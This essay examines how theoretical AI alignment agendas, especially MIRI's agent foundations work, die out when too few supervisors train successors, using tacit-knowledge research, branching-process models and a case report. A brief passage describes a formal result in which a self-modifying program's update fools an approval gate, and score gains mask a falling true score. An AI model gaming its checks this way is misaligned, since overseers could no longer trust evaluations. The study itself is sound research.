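# When research agendas in AI alignment lack senior researchers to train successors

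## What it takes to pass a research agenda on

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, including future systems far more capable than present ones. Much of the field is experimental, and researchers train models, probe them and adjust the training. A smaller part is theoretical and relies on definitions and proofs. Some of the theoretical lines of work depend on a few senior people, and when those people leave, lose their posts or stop teaching, the work may stop too. This may mean only that nobody was left who could teach the ideas, though it can look like evidence against them.

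A research agenda is a set of questions, methods and standards of progress that several researchers pursue over years. The questions are the easiest part to write down. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, sets out an agenda under headings such as realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and value specification. A newcomer can learn from such headings what the problems are, but not which version of a problem deserves a year's work or when a proof counts as an advance. Newcomers usually learn that judgment from a supervisor (or mentor), a senior researcher who can choose problems within the agenda and teach others to do so. A successor is a trained researcher who carries the agenda on and can in turn supervise others. A student who writes two good papers under direction and then takes a job elsewhere has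 added to the agenda's results but has not become a successor.

People say that an agenda has "died" in different situations. An agenda is paused when work has stopped but its supervisors are still around and would resume if they had the time or money. It is shrinking when fewer people work on it but somebody still trains newcomers. Shrinking is ordinary. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) fitted a simple growth-and-decay model to publications in that field and found that new topics spread within a few years and fade over decades. An agenda is lost when nobody can train a successor any longer, even though the papers survive. A later group may revive it from the papers, but has to rebuild the judgment that went with them. Publication counts cannot distinguish a pause from a loss, since both show no new papers. Telling them apart requires knowing who could still supervise the work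 and whether they would.

### When can an agent trust a changed version of itself?

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how they reason, meant to help align very capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made this research its focus in 2013 and closed the team working on it in 2024.

An AI system might be able to rewrite its own code or build a more intelligent successor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that each agent then holds all the power in one sense, the first because it decides what to build and the second because it is so much smarter. The first agent must decide whether to proceed without knowing what its successor will do. *Vingean reflection* describes how the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but had good grounds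 to believe it would play to win because they understood how it searched through possible games. The problem is to say precisely when this kind of trust is justified.

The natural first attempt uses proof. Let the agent approve a successor if it can prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, tried the most straightforward version and ran into a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Write □P for "P is provable" in some formal system. Löb's theorem is

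□(□P → P) → □P.

If the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can already prove P. Taking P to be a falsehood such as 0 = 1 shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that reasons within the system therefore cannot give its successor a blanket endorsement that covers proofs nobody has found yet. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) concludes that such an agent cannot trust itself or another agent that it knows to reason correctly by the same rules.

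Löb published his theorem in 1955, and applying it takes a few lines, but deciding what to require instead of proof is much harder. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with expected utility, where Löb's obstacle does not arise. Under its definition, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that agent. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier moments of an agent trust later ones in this sense, so that the properties repeat through time like tiles across a floor.

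With that definition, a theorem is easy to prove. Suppose an agent chooses its whole policy at once, as a complete table of what to do in every situation. For any policy π that includes self-modification, there is a policy eff(π) with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, π and eff(π) have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation has fixed everything in advance and there is no later decision-maker to trust. They then let the agent choose one action at a time. The theorem now holds only if they assume that the separate choices already fit together well, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". Both proofs are short and sound, and the difficulty lies in the definitions and assumptions.

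*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal version of the same worry. Suppose an automatic gate must approve exactly those updates that improve a program. For any such gate, there is an update that checks whether the gate approves it, then performs badly if so and well if not, so every possible gate errs on some update. With a bounded test and a finite list of proposals, a search can reliably find improvements, but only in the test score. A chain of updates can raise that score at every step while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues state that the ingredients of the proof are classical and that their contribution is the formalization.

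So one informal question has led to an impossibility result, a theorem that is too easy, and a second impossibility result with a partial way around it. Someone has to judge which of these, if any, captures what people originally feared. Resolution, an alignment theory nonprofit launched in 2026, suggests in its founding announcement that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and adds that people acquire this judgment through long experience and intensive mentorship.

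### What the laser builders could not learn from papers

Skill of this sort is usually called tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that nobody has put, or can put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions. He had reached the idea by studying laboratories that were trying to copy a new laser, work he reported in *The TEA Set* (1974).

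The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

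Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. In four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he traced, someone worked at the other laboratory for a time. Every laboratory that served as a source had built a working laser, and respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built one. One British group made what seemed to its members an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work, and they gave up after failing to find out why.

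Collins later described one of the missing pieces in a *Q&A* with Physics Today (2021). A builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance was too high and the device would not lase. Anyone who had been to a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built the same. Visitors could also learn what did not matter. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one of its pupils found impossible. But a second British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

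Some details were missing from the papers because researchers kept them secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that you publish enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. But secrecy does not explain the cases where the source laboratory's own researchers did not know which details were important.

Tacit knowledge can become explicit as a science advances. Collins observes that people learn to state things they had not realised they knew, and manufacturers turn delicate procedures into ready-made devices. *A little knowledge* (2014), a *Nature* editorial, reports an argument that better communication, including video, is already making much of this know-how explicit. If that is right, supervisors matter most while an agenda is young and has no textbook. Agent foundations is at that stage, and the most directly relevant finding for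 it is that no go-between could teach others to build the laser without having built one. By analogy, someone who only reads and explains an agenda's papers could keep them in circulation and still be unable to train a successor.

### Why slow feedback may matter more than theory as such

The builder of a TEA laser can at least tell when it works. Collins recalled to Physics Today that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. He next studied the early gravitational-wave detectors, which had no such test because physicists disagreed over whether a working detector should register anything at all. Repeating the experiments could not settle these disputes, so they ended through broad agreement among specialists.

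Agent foundations resembles the detectors. Altair (2025), who works in the area, writes in *Agent foundations* that experiments on powerful agents are impossible because such agents do not exist yet, and that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Checking a proof will not reveal that a definition in it was wrong, so a student working alone can spend two years proving correct theorems about the wrong thing. An experienced supervisor may notice the problem in an afternoon, and so provides some of the correction that experimenters get from their apparatus.

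The mathematician William Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, gives this some support. He argues that mathematical knowledge is held mainly in the minds of a community, with documents secondary. One specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, while even specialists need hours or days to read the same proof in a paper. He adds that fields differ, and that documents come much closer to conveying the subject in some algebraic fields. Jaffe and Quinn, however, warn in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from himself to others. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, object to arguing from any one mathematician's testimony, and cite an experiment in which 29 of 109 mathematicians judged an elementary proof valid and 80 judged it invalid.

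Collins chose to study experimenters because their tacit knowledge is embodied in visible objects, and he acknowledged surveys in which theorists report learning little outside formal channels. He replied that a source of knowledge can be important even if people don't notice it, which is reasonable but hard to test. However, a theorist needs no apparatus, so a patient reader has nearly all the materials on the page. It therefore seems too broad to claim that theory in general depends more on supervision than experiment does. A narrower and more plausible claim is that dependence on supervision is greatest where the definitions are unsettled and nothing outside the group corrects mistakes quickly.

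### Five explanations of decline

Critics also use the same lack of correction as an argument against the work. In a long comment on Altair's essay, a reader from outside the field argued that approaches without a tight loop between theory and observation almost always fail. Another reader replied that Turing machines and information theory began as this kind of thinking. Because the feature that makes supervisors valuable also gives critics a reason to think the agenda is poor, the possible causes of decline are harder to distinguish.

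The supervision explanation holds that an agenda declines because too few people can train successors, regardless of its merit. If so, there should be more able applicants than supervisors can take on, and funding should sometimes go unspent because nobody is available to lead the work. The agenda should decline soon after a supervisor leaves, even if nobody's opinion of the ideas has changed. A single trained person arriving somewhere else should be enough to restart the work there.

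According to the merit explanation, informed people have judged the agenda unpromising. If this explanation is correct, we would expect criticism of the results to come first instead, and departures to follow. We would also expect people who have worked on the agenda to leave while posts and students are still available, and to give reasons that concern the research problems themselves. Few qualified people would be likely to accept funding offered for new supervisors.

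When an agenda stops for lack of money or of a host organisation (a body that employs researchers, raises their funds and gives them a place to work), there should still be trained people who want to continue but cannot. Demski was in this position after MIRI closed its team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he reports that he had been out of a job for over a month and intended to carry on with much the same research. Work that stops for this reason should stop when contracts end and resume when new ones begin, unless the pause lasts so long that the supervisors settle into other careers.

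Newcomers may also prefer other work because of its pay or prospects, or because their friends are doing it. If this is the cause, willing supervisors would have unfilled places. A field can also become less attractive as people leave it. Thurston remarks that most mathematicians dislike being lonely and struggle to stay excited about a subject without colleagues who share the excitement.

Finally, supervisors change interests. They are still employed, funded and teaching, but they teach something else, and their students follow. Thurston, for example, moved on from foliations, the subject in which he had made his name. The agenda loses its supervisor as it would if they had died, except that they could in principle go back.

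These explanations can all be true of one agenda, with one leading to another. A funder who thinks poorly of an agenda pays for two supervisors where it might have paid for six. The two turn applicants away, and those applicants train in something else. Ten years later, the agenda has a shortage of supervisors because the funder doubted its merit. The reverse can also happen. An agenda with few successors produces few results, and outsiders conclude from this that the ideas were weak.

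Statistics on declining fields have the same ambiguity, because they don't show whether a field declined for lack of merit or because its skills weren't passed on. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) studied biomedical subfields and found that those whose findings stayed within close-knit groups of scientists were more likely to collapse abruptly. It suggests that findings made under shared assumptions, methods and resources are less likely to replicate among outsiders, which is close to saying that the findings were weak. But outsiders also could not replicate the TEA laser from journal articles, even though the laser was sound.

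To tell whether an agenda ended for lack of supervisors rather than for another reason, we need to know whether one more supervisor would have kept it going with the same funding and reputation. Few records contain direct evidence of this. The closest evidence comes from cases where a supervisor leaves for reasons unrelated to the merit of the work, but in a group of three or four people, the outcome may still depend on luck.

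## How a small agenda can die out by chance

A simple model, which Francis Galton and the mathematician Henry William Watson developed in the 1870s to study surnames, gives a rough idea of how much chance can affect whether an agenda survives. In the preface to *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* (Watson and Galton, 1874), Galton reports a common observation that the families of prominent men tend to die out. People had hastily concluded that comfort and intellect reduce fertility, but the botanist Alphonse de Candolle had pointed out that many families die out through ordinary chance. Galton argues that until someone works out how many, the disappearance of a surname cannot show that its bearers were less fertile. The same objection applies to concluding that a research agenda's ideas were poor because it disappeared.

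Galton first tried the calculation by hand, starting with 10,000 people, and gave up after a few steps because it was tedious. He then put the problem to the readers of a mathematical periodical, and finally to Watson. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012) calls Galton's scheme a null model, a calculation of what would happen if only chance made families differ.

Agendas pass from supervisor to successor somewhat as surnames pass from father to son. *The classical origin of modern mathematics* (2016) traced mathematicians' academic genealogies and found that students very often work in their mentor's discipline. But a discipline is far broader than an agenda, so a student can abandon a mentor's agenda without leaving the discipline.

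### From one supervisor to a line of successors

Suppose each supervisor trains a random number of successors and then retires. Let p₀ be the probability of leaving no successor, p₁ the probability of leaving one, and so on, and let m be the average number of successors. Assume these probabilities are the same for every supervisor, and that the number each supervisor trains doesn't depend on how many the others train. A line consists of one supervisor, their successors, their successors' successors, and so on. The line is extinct once a generation has no members.

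Let q be the probability that a line eventually dies out. If its founder leaves k successors, each of them starts a new line, and all k lines must die out, which has probability qᵏ. Adding up the possibilities gives

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

If we call the right-hand side g(q), then g(1) = 1 because the probabilities add up to 1, so q = 1 always solves the equation. Abraham and Delmas explain in *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits* (2015) that the equation can also have a smaller solution, so Watson and Galton were too hasty in concluding that all surnames tend to disappear. The French mathematician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé seems to have known the right answer by 1845.

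Let qₙ be the probability that the line is extinct by generation n. Then q₀ = 0 and, by the same reasoning as before, qₙ₊₁ = g(qₙ). These probabilities rise towards a limit, which must solve q = g(q). They can never pass any solution r, because g is an increasing function, so if qₙ ≤ r then qₙ₊₁ = g(qₙ) ≤ g(r) = r. The limit, and so the correct solution, is therefore the smallest one.

Whether that solution is below 1 depends on m. The curve y = g(q) meets the diagonal y = q at q = 1, where the curve's slope is m, and it is no steeper anywhere to the left. If m is at most 1, the curve falls more slowly than the diagonal to the left of q = 1, so it stays above the diagonal and extinction is certain. The exception is when every supervisor leaves exactly one successor, because the curve is then the diagonal itself and the line of successors never ends. If m is above 1, the curve dips below the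 diagonal just to the left of q = 1. If p₀ is also positive, the curve starts above the diagonal at q = 0, so the two cross in between, and the value of q where they cross is the probability of extinction.

A line dies out even at m = 1, when supervisors replace themselves on average. The average across all lines stays at one because a few grow while most end. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (2011) notes that the average time to extinction is finite when m is below 1 but infinite when m equals 1, so extinction can be certain and still take very long.

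To get numbers, we need the probabilities themselves. When a supervisor has many trainees and each has a small, independent chance of becoming a supervisor, the number who do so approximately follows the Poisson distribution, pₖ = e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!. Substituting this into g gives

q = exp(m(q − 1)).

If each supervisor trains an average of one successor who also becomes a supervisor (m = 1), a line that starts with one supervisor has about a 16% chance of still existing after ten generations. The surviving lines have about six supervisors each on average, so anyone who looked only at them would think that supervisors usually more than replace themselves.

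### Five supervisors and fifty

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real agenda. Suppose a supervisor takes four trainees a year for five years, and 6% of them become supervisors in the same agenda. Then m = 20 × 0.06 = 1.2, and the smallest solution of the equation is q ≈ 0.69. More than two lines in three die out, even though the average supervisor more than replaces themselves. (Using the exact binomial distribution for 20 trainees instead of the Poisson gives 0.67, so the approximation makes little difference.)

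An agenda with five independent supervisors dies out only if all five lines do, which has a probability of q⁵, or about 15%. With fifty supervisors, the probability is less than one in a hundred million. The table shows how these results change with the share of trainees who become supervisors.

| Share of 20 trainees who become supervisors | m | One line dies out | Five lines all die out | Five lines all die out within three generations | Fifty lines all die out |
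|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | certain | certain | 24% | certain |
| 5% | 1.0 | certain | certain | 10% | certain |
| 6% | 1.2 | 69% | 15% | 3% | almost never |
| 7.5% | 1.5 | 42% | 1% | 0.6% | almost never |

The 15% is the chance that the agenda ever dies out. If ten years pass between a supervisor's start and their successors' start, the chance of extinction within three generations, or thirty years, is only about 3%. So in this version of the model, if m were 1.2, chance alone would seldom end a five-person agenda within a decade or two. But an agenda with a single supervisor would have a 30% chance of ending in the first generation.

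Since m is the number of people each supervisor trains multiplied by the share who become supervisors, raising either by a quarter takes m from 1.2 to 1.5. Five supervisors could together train 125 people instead of 100, or they could still train 100 and have seven or eight become supervisors instead of six. Either change cuts the agenda's risk of dying out from 15% to about 1%. Keeping one or two more people might require only a couple of permanent posts, while 25 more trainees need places, stipends and a good deal of supervision. But a programme that doubled its intake without adding posts might halve the share who stay, leaving m unchanged.

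Universities offer a rough comparison for the 6%. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, used the reproductive number from epidemiology to describe how professors produce PhD graduates who later become professors. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, applied the method to data for 2006 to 2021. They found that an engineering professor produces about 8.1 PhD graduates over a 20-year career, and that about one graduate in eight gets a tenure-track post. In environmental engineering, the figure was 17.3 graduates, which implies that close to 6% get such a post, although Roy and colleagues warn that some universities count these professors under another heading.

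Roy and colleagues calculated these shares by assuming that the number of posts stays fixed, so the average professor is followed by exactly one other. The discipline can then last indefinitely while agendas within it disappear, because someone from a different agenda can fill a vacant post. If no agenda has an advantage, each has an m of 1, and most will eventually lose their last supervisor. An agenda's m can stay above 1 only if someone creates new posts or its researchers fill posts that other agendas held.

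### Most supervisors leave few students and a few leave many

Under the Poisson distribution, all supervisors have the same expected number of students. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) compared a branching model with the records of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. The number of students per mathematician fitted a mixture of two groups, which they call "haves" and "have-nots". The haves trained an average of about 9.8 students each, and the have-nots about 0.47.

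Such inequality makes extinction more likely at the same m, because more lines end immediately and a few prolific people produce most of the successors. Epidemiologists see the same effect when a few "superspreaders" cause most infections. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* notes that simulated outbreaks with very unequal spread often die out early. If the number of successors follows a geometric distribution instead of a Poisson one, leaving no successor is the most likely result, but large numbers are also more common. The solution to the equation is then q = 1/m. At m = 1.2, a single line dies out with probability 0.83, and five lines all die out with a probability of about 40%, compared with 15% before. Even at m = 1.5, the probability for five lines is 13% instead of 1%.

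Malmgren and colleagues also found that the number of students a researcher trains is related to the number their mentor trained. Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more students than the model predicts. When a mentor had ten or more students, those trained in the first third of the mentor's career later had 29% more students than expected, and those trained in the last third had 31% fewer. The data do not show whether mentors taught less well as they aged or attracted different students. Either way, a famous supervisor's total number of students may give too hopeful a picture of an agenda that now depends on the most recent ones. The records also count all students, only some of whom would continue their mentor's research agenda.

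Surnames come from one parent, but a researcher may have several supervisors. *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* (2015) identifies this as a major difference between academic communities and the usual branching process. Counting the same successor once for each supervisor can cause serious errors in estimating m. Suppose five supervisors report an average of 1.2 successors each, or six in total, but every successor had two of the five as supervisors. Then there are only three successors, and m is 0.6 rather than 1.2.

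### When supervisors share an employer

In the worked example, five supervisors were safer than one because five independent failures were unlikely. Supervisors who share a host organisation can all lose their posts on the same day, as happened to MIRI's agent foundations team in 2024. Suppose the agenda's only host has a 10% chance of closing in each generation, and everyone moves to other work if it does. With m = 1.2, the probability that a group of five dies out within three generations rises from 3% to about 30%. For a group of fifty, it is still 27%, so recruiting more people to the same organisation gives almost no protection against this risk. If the fifty were split between two hosts that closed independently, the chance of losing both within three generations would be about 7%.

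The ecologist Russell Lande worked out this contrast for animal populations in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (1993). The independent luck of individuals averages out in large populations, while bad years and catastrophes threaten populations of every size. If a population tends to grow, its average time to extinction increases almost exponentially with its maximum size when luck is independent, but only as a power of that size when bad years or catastrophes affect all its members. Lande also finds that even a population of modest size can last a long time if it recovers quickly enough between catastrophes, though he assumes that each one removes a fixed proportion of the population.

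An employer's closure may also leave some people willing to continue elsewhere. De Lima and Machado (2026), in *Catastrophe-dispersion models in random and varying environments across generations*, study colonies that grow until a catastrophe strikes, after which any survivors scatter and found new colonies. If every survivor can found one, losing the original colony may even increase the number of colonies. But places may be limited. If five researchers lose their jobs and choose at random among three organisations, each with room for one new group under one leader, about 2.6 new groups result on average, because some researchers pick the same place. The number of willing hosts then limits the agenda as much as the number of trained people does.

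Shared conditions can also vary without any closure, as when funding is plentiful for one generation and scarce for the next. De Lima and Machado show that the long-run result then depends on the average logarithm of m, not on the average of m. Suppose that m is 2 in good generations and 0.4 in bad ones, and that both are equally common. The average is 1.2, as in the worked example. But ten supervisors become twenty after a good generation, and those twenty become eight after a bad one. The agenda loses a fifth of its supervisors over each such pair of generations and is certain to die out eventually. A funder could prevent this by spreading the same total amount more evenly.

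### Newcomers, people in other jobs and old papers

Established researchers sometimes join an agenda from other subjects, as Daniel Murfet came to alignment from mathematics. Even a small flow of such people can make up for poor internal succession. An agenda with an m of 0.8 is certain to disappear without newcomers, but if one outsider per generation joins as a supervisor, the average number of supervisors settles at five. Five supervisors leave an average of four successors, and the newcomer brings the total back to five.

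Entry also means that an agenda can restart after dying out. *Subcritical branching processes in random environment with immigration stopped at zero* (2019) studies "life periods", which run from the arrival of the first newcomers at an empty site until the site is empty again. An agenda might have several such periods, separated by decades. However, the model treats newcomers the same whether they arrive at an empty site or join a living group. Collins's laser builders could not succeed from papers alone, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Newcomers are probably most useful while someone in the agenda can still teach them.

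People who have trained in an agenda and then taken other jobs are a different kind of reserve, similar to dormant seeds and spores, which do not reproduce but can become active again. *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks* (Blath, Hermann and Slowik, 2020) compares populations with and without such a reserve. In constant conditions, a simple growing population is less likely to survive with a reserve, because some members go dormant instead of reproducing. When harsh and healthy periods alternate, a population with a reserve can sometimes survive where one without it is certain to die out. This can hold even after accounting for the resources needed to maintain the reserve. By analogy, an agenda with unsteady funding may benefit from former members who could return, if they keep their skills and have jobs to return to.

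Dormant people can leave for good or die, and eventually only the papers remain. The branching model does not include papers, and in it the number of supervisors stays at zero once it gets there. Because papers last much longer than careers and can reach readers whom the original group never met, complete extinction is less likely than in the model.

### Bad luck or a bad idea

So far m has been a given number, but it may depend partly on the agenda's merit. Promising work can attract stronger trainees and more funding for posts, and more of the trainees may stay. In that case, informed people's doubts about an agenda would lower m. But m could equally be low because an agenda that everyone admires has too few posts. It may also fall as a group shrinks, if Thurston is right that most mathematicians dislike being lonely.

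Palaeontologists have had a similar dispute about extinct species. Raup (1981), in *Extinction*, asked whether species die out through "bad genes or bad luck", and examined how steady random loss and occasional catastrophes could each cause extinction without selection. Stanley, Signor and colleagues used simulations and calculations based on measured rates for species, and concluded that chance fluctuations at constant rates almost certainly do not explain the rise and fall of many real groups. The disagreement is partly about scale, because independent luck averages out in a group with hundreds of members, so a large decline there needs some other cause, whereas an agenda with three or four supervisors may shrink that much by chance alone.

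Decline is still some evidence that m, the average number of successors each supervisor trains, is low. If a healthy agenda (m = 1.2) and a failing one (m = 0.8) each start with five supervisors, the failing one is about seven times as likely to die out within three generations. But the conclusion also depends on how common each kind is. If nine in ten agendas were healthy, slightly more than half of those that died out in this period would be healthy ones that had bad luck.

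Even with a complete record of who trained whom, we could not tell whether an extinct agenda was unlucky or bound to fail. Abraham and Delmas prove that growing lines which happen to die out have the same distribution of family trees as lines that were shrinking from the start. With a Poisson distribution, the matching shrinking line has an average of m × q successors per supervisor, which in the worked example is 1.2 × 0.69, or about 0.82. Even if we knew that m had been 0.82, we would still have to find out whether trainees left because they doubted the ideas or because nobody could offer them a post.

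## Case report: MIRI's agent foundations team up to its closure in 2024

MIRI's leaders explained publicly why they stopped supporting agent foundations, and a group of trainees who had worked under one of those leaders published a frank discussion of what had gone wrong. Few other agendas have written accounts like these.

### Recruits, workshops and a change of priorities

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with clear reasoning and the risk of human extinction, before turning to agent foundations in 2013.

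Hardly anyone did this kind of research at the time, so MIRI had to find people with mathematical ability and teach them. It invited them to workshops, where they spent several days working on open problems with the staff, and later to summer fellowships lasting a few weeks. One of its most productive recruits was Nate Soares, who was working at Google when MIRI invited him to become a research associate. About a year later he was a full-time research fellow and had written twelve papers, nine of them as main author. But in June 2015 he took over the running of MIRI as executive director.

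Others did not stay. In a comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), a research associate from MIRI's early years recalls joining in the hope of doing the mathematics of decision theory. The associate found less of it going on than expected, was overwhelmed by the many email discussions about saving the world, and left later that year.

Paul Christiano left for a different reason. He wrote several agent foundations papers. Ngo recounts in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that he then began to argue that people might build very capable AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He joined OpenAI to work on aligning such systems. His departure fits the merit explanation because his reason concerned the research itself.

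More money might have paid for more recruits. Ngo reports that Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. The next year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy explained in 2017 that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would do little to attract new people to the field. Ngo, an advocate of the work, objects that these researchers did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Counting a shortage of recruits against an agenda, as Dewey did, also makes the shortage harder to end.

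MIRI's priorities were changing too. In 2017 it began a programme of engineering-heavy research, which remained its main focus until 2020, so agent foundations had been its first priority for only about four years. Its training efforts changed to match. One employee in this period selected participants for workshops on AI risk, interviewed engineers and managed a scheme that paid people to study machine learning for three months. These efforts may well have brought good people into AI safety, but they were not meant to produce supervisors for agent foundations.

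### Private by default

In *2018 update: our new research directions*, Soares (2018) presented the new programme on behalf of a group of staff. MIRI had decided on "less default sharing" of its research, so results stayed inside the organisation unless someone made a case for releasing them. MIRI feared that a better understanding of intelligence would also help companies build more powerful AI. The agent foundations researchers still published some work under this policy, such as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019).

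In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski writes that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research and that, in his impression, this slows it down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He still thinks some work should be secret, roughly the kind that would make AI dangerously capable, but his time at MIRI left him feeling burned out about secrecy. His colleagues assumed something would happen if they came up with a sufficiently good result, but it was never clear to him what.

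This is one researcher's impression, but it fits what others report about how they work. In *Agent foundations*, Altair says he has never felt the need to run an experiment. The closest he comes is looking for earlier papers on an idea or checking his thinking with other researchers. A secrecy rule directly restricts those conversations, and once other people adopt it, there are fewer papers to find. Potential recruits also have less to read and fewer people to ask.

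In December 2020 Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. His judgement did not cover agent foundations, but MIRI scaled back its alignment research more broadly in late 2020 and 2021, according to a year-end funding update (MIRI, 2024).

During 2021 and 2022 the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI put no effort into expanding it. A small team can stay the same size for years because nobody leaves, and still have no successors when somebody does. Around 2022 a MIRI employee wrote in an online comment that MIRI would put everything it had into an idea that offered a significant amount of hope, but knew of none. The employee added that MIRI would also keep funding work that offered only a "tiny scrap of hope", because the problem was so important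 and the world had so little idea how to solve it.

### A year with a reluctant supervisor

In September 2022 Soares began supervising a new group of junior researchers at MIRI, separate from the Agent Foundations team. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa started it. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, and Jeremy Gillen followed in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and Kwa says that nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Four members gave their accounts of the year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), an online dialogue to which Soares replied.

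Soares met the group in one week out of every six, for about four hours a day. That averages more than three hours a week, a good deal of a senior researcher's time, but the group could spend the five weeks between meetings on a bad idea before he told them it was bad. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares told him that this would be a greater burden on him.

The first aim was to characterise the "sharp left turn", the prospect that an AI's abilities will at some point carry over to new situations while its alignment does not. This became an attempt to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Kwa says the members usually examined a problem, realised that it was intractable or not what they really wanted, and dropped it after a few days or months. He felt they learned very little from the directions they dropped.

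Kwa blamed a mixture of the group's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of talking to him. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, so the group learned to voice fewer disagreements. Kwa once asked Soares which projects outside the main direction he would approve of, and came away with two. He worked on them on and off for a few months, made little progress and went back for advice. Soares said he had never been excited about either, and had only meant that they might not be totally useless if Kwa felt drawn to them. Barnett also thought the group had often lost months on work that Soares didn't find promising.

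Soares was trying to teach what MIRI calls deconfusion, the skill of turning a vague puzzle into a problem precise enough to work on. Kwa describes two steps. The researcher first finds conflicting intuitions that something is possible and that it is impossible, then works through cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. In one exercise, about free will, a driver passing a cliff feels able to swerve off it, yet could not have done so in a deterministic universe. A researcher in the right frame of mind was supposed to find this an exciting problem, but Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could". He became more competent at the second step, but never managed the first and did not know how Soares did it. Hebbar similarly says that when a problem is not yet formal, a person may have enough sense of it to work on it but be unable to pass that sense on.

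This is tacit knowledge, and here even regular contact with an expert did not always pass it on. But unlike the laser builders Collins studied, Soares had no clear success to show, so Kwa could not tell whether he was failing to learn a valuable skill or whether there was less to learn than Soares supposed.

Gillen had a much better experience, which he called "strongly positive", and said he had learned more in those months than in any other part of his life. In the last few months Soares looked at the group's research and pointed out where it was going wrong, which Gillen found incredibly valuable. Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems puzzled him, since learning to produce such problems was a large part of the point. Kwa replied that people learn a skill best on tasks they succeed at least half the time, and that the group's tasks had been far too hard.

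One of Gillen's examples shows what the teaching could achieve. He wanted a simple model of an agent that improves its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal means. He started with an agent that represents the world as a network of variables with probabilities attached, so that it can replace part of the network with a more detailed version and leave the goal unchanged. Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to model its own future planning, which led the group independently to the motivation for earlier MIRI work on Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a reasoner whose thoughts one cannot predict. Gillen says none of this was new to other people, but he now understood why earlier researchers had thought the problem worth posing.

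Barnett's view was between the two. He thought the group finally understood what Soares wanted from it around June 2023, but that by then it was "too little, too late". He also thought he had become much better at thinking about alignment, and that he could not have learned Soares's picture of the problem from MIRI's public writings. Everyone who judged the research itself was disappointed. Gillen said the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment.

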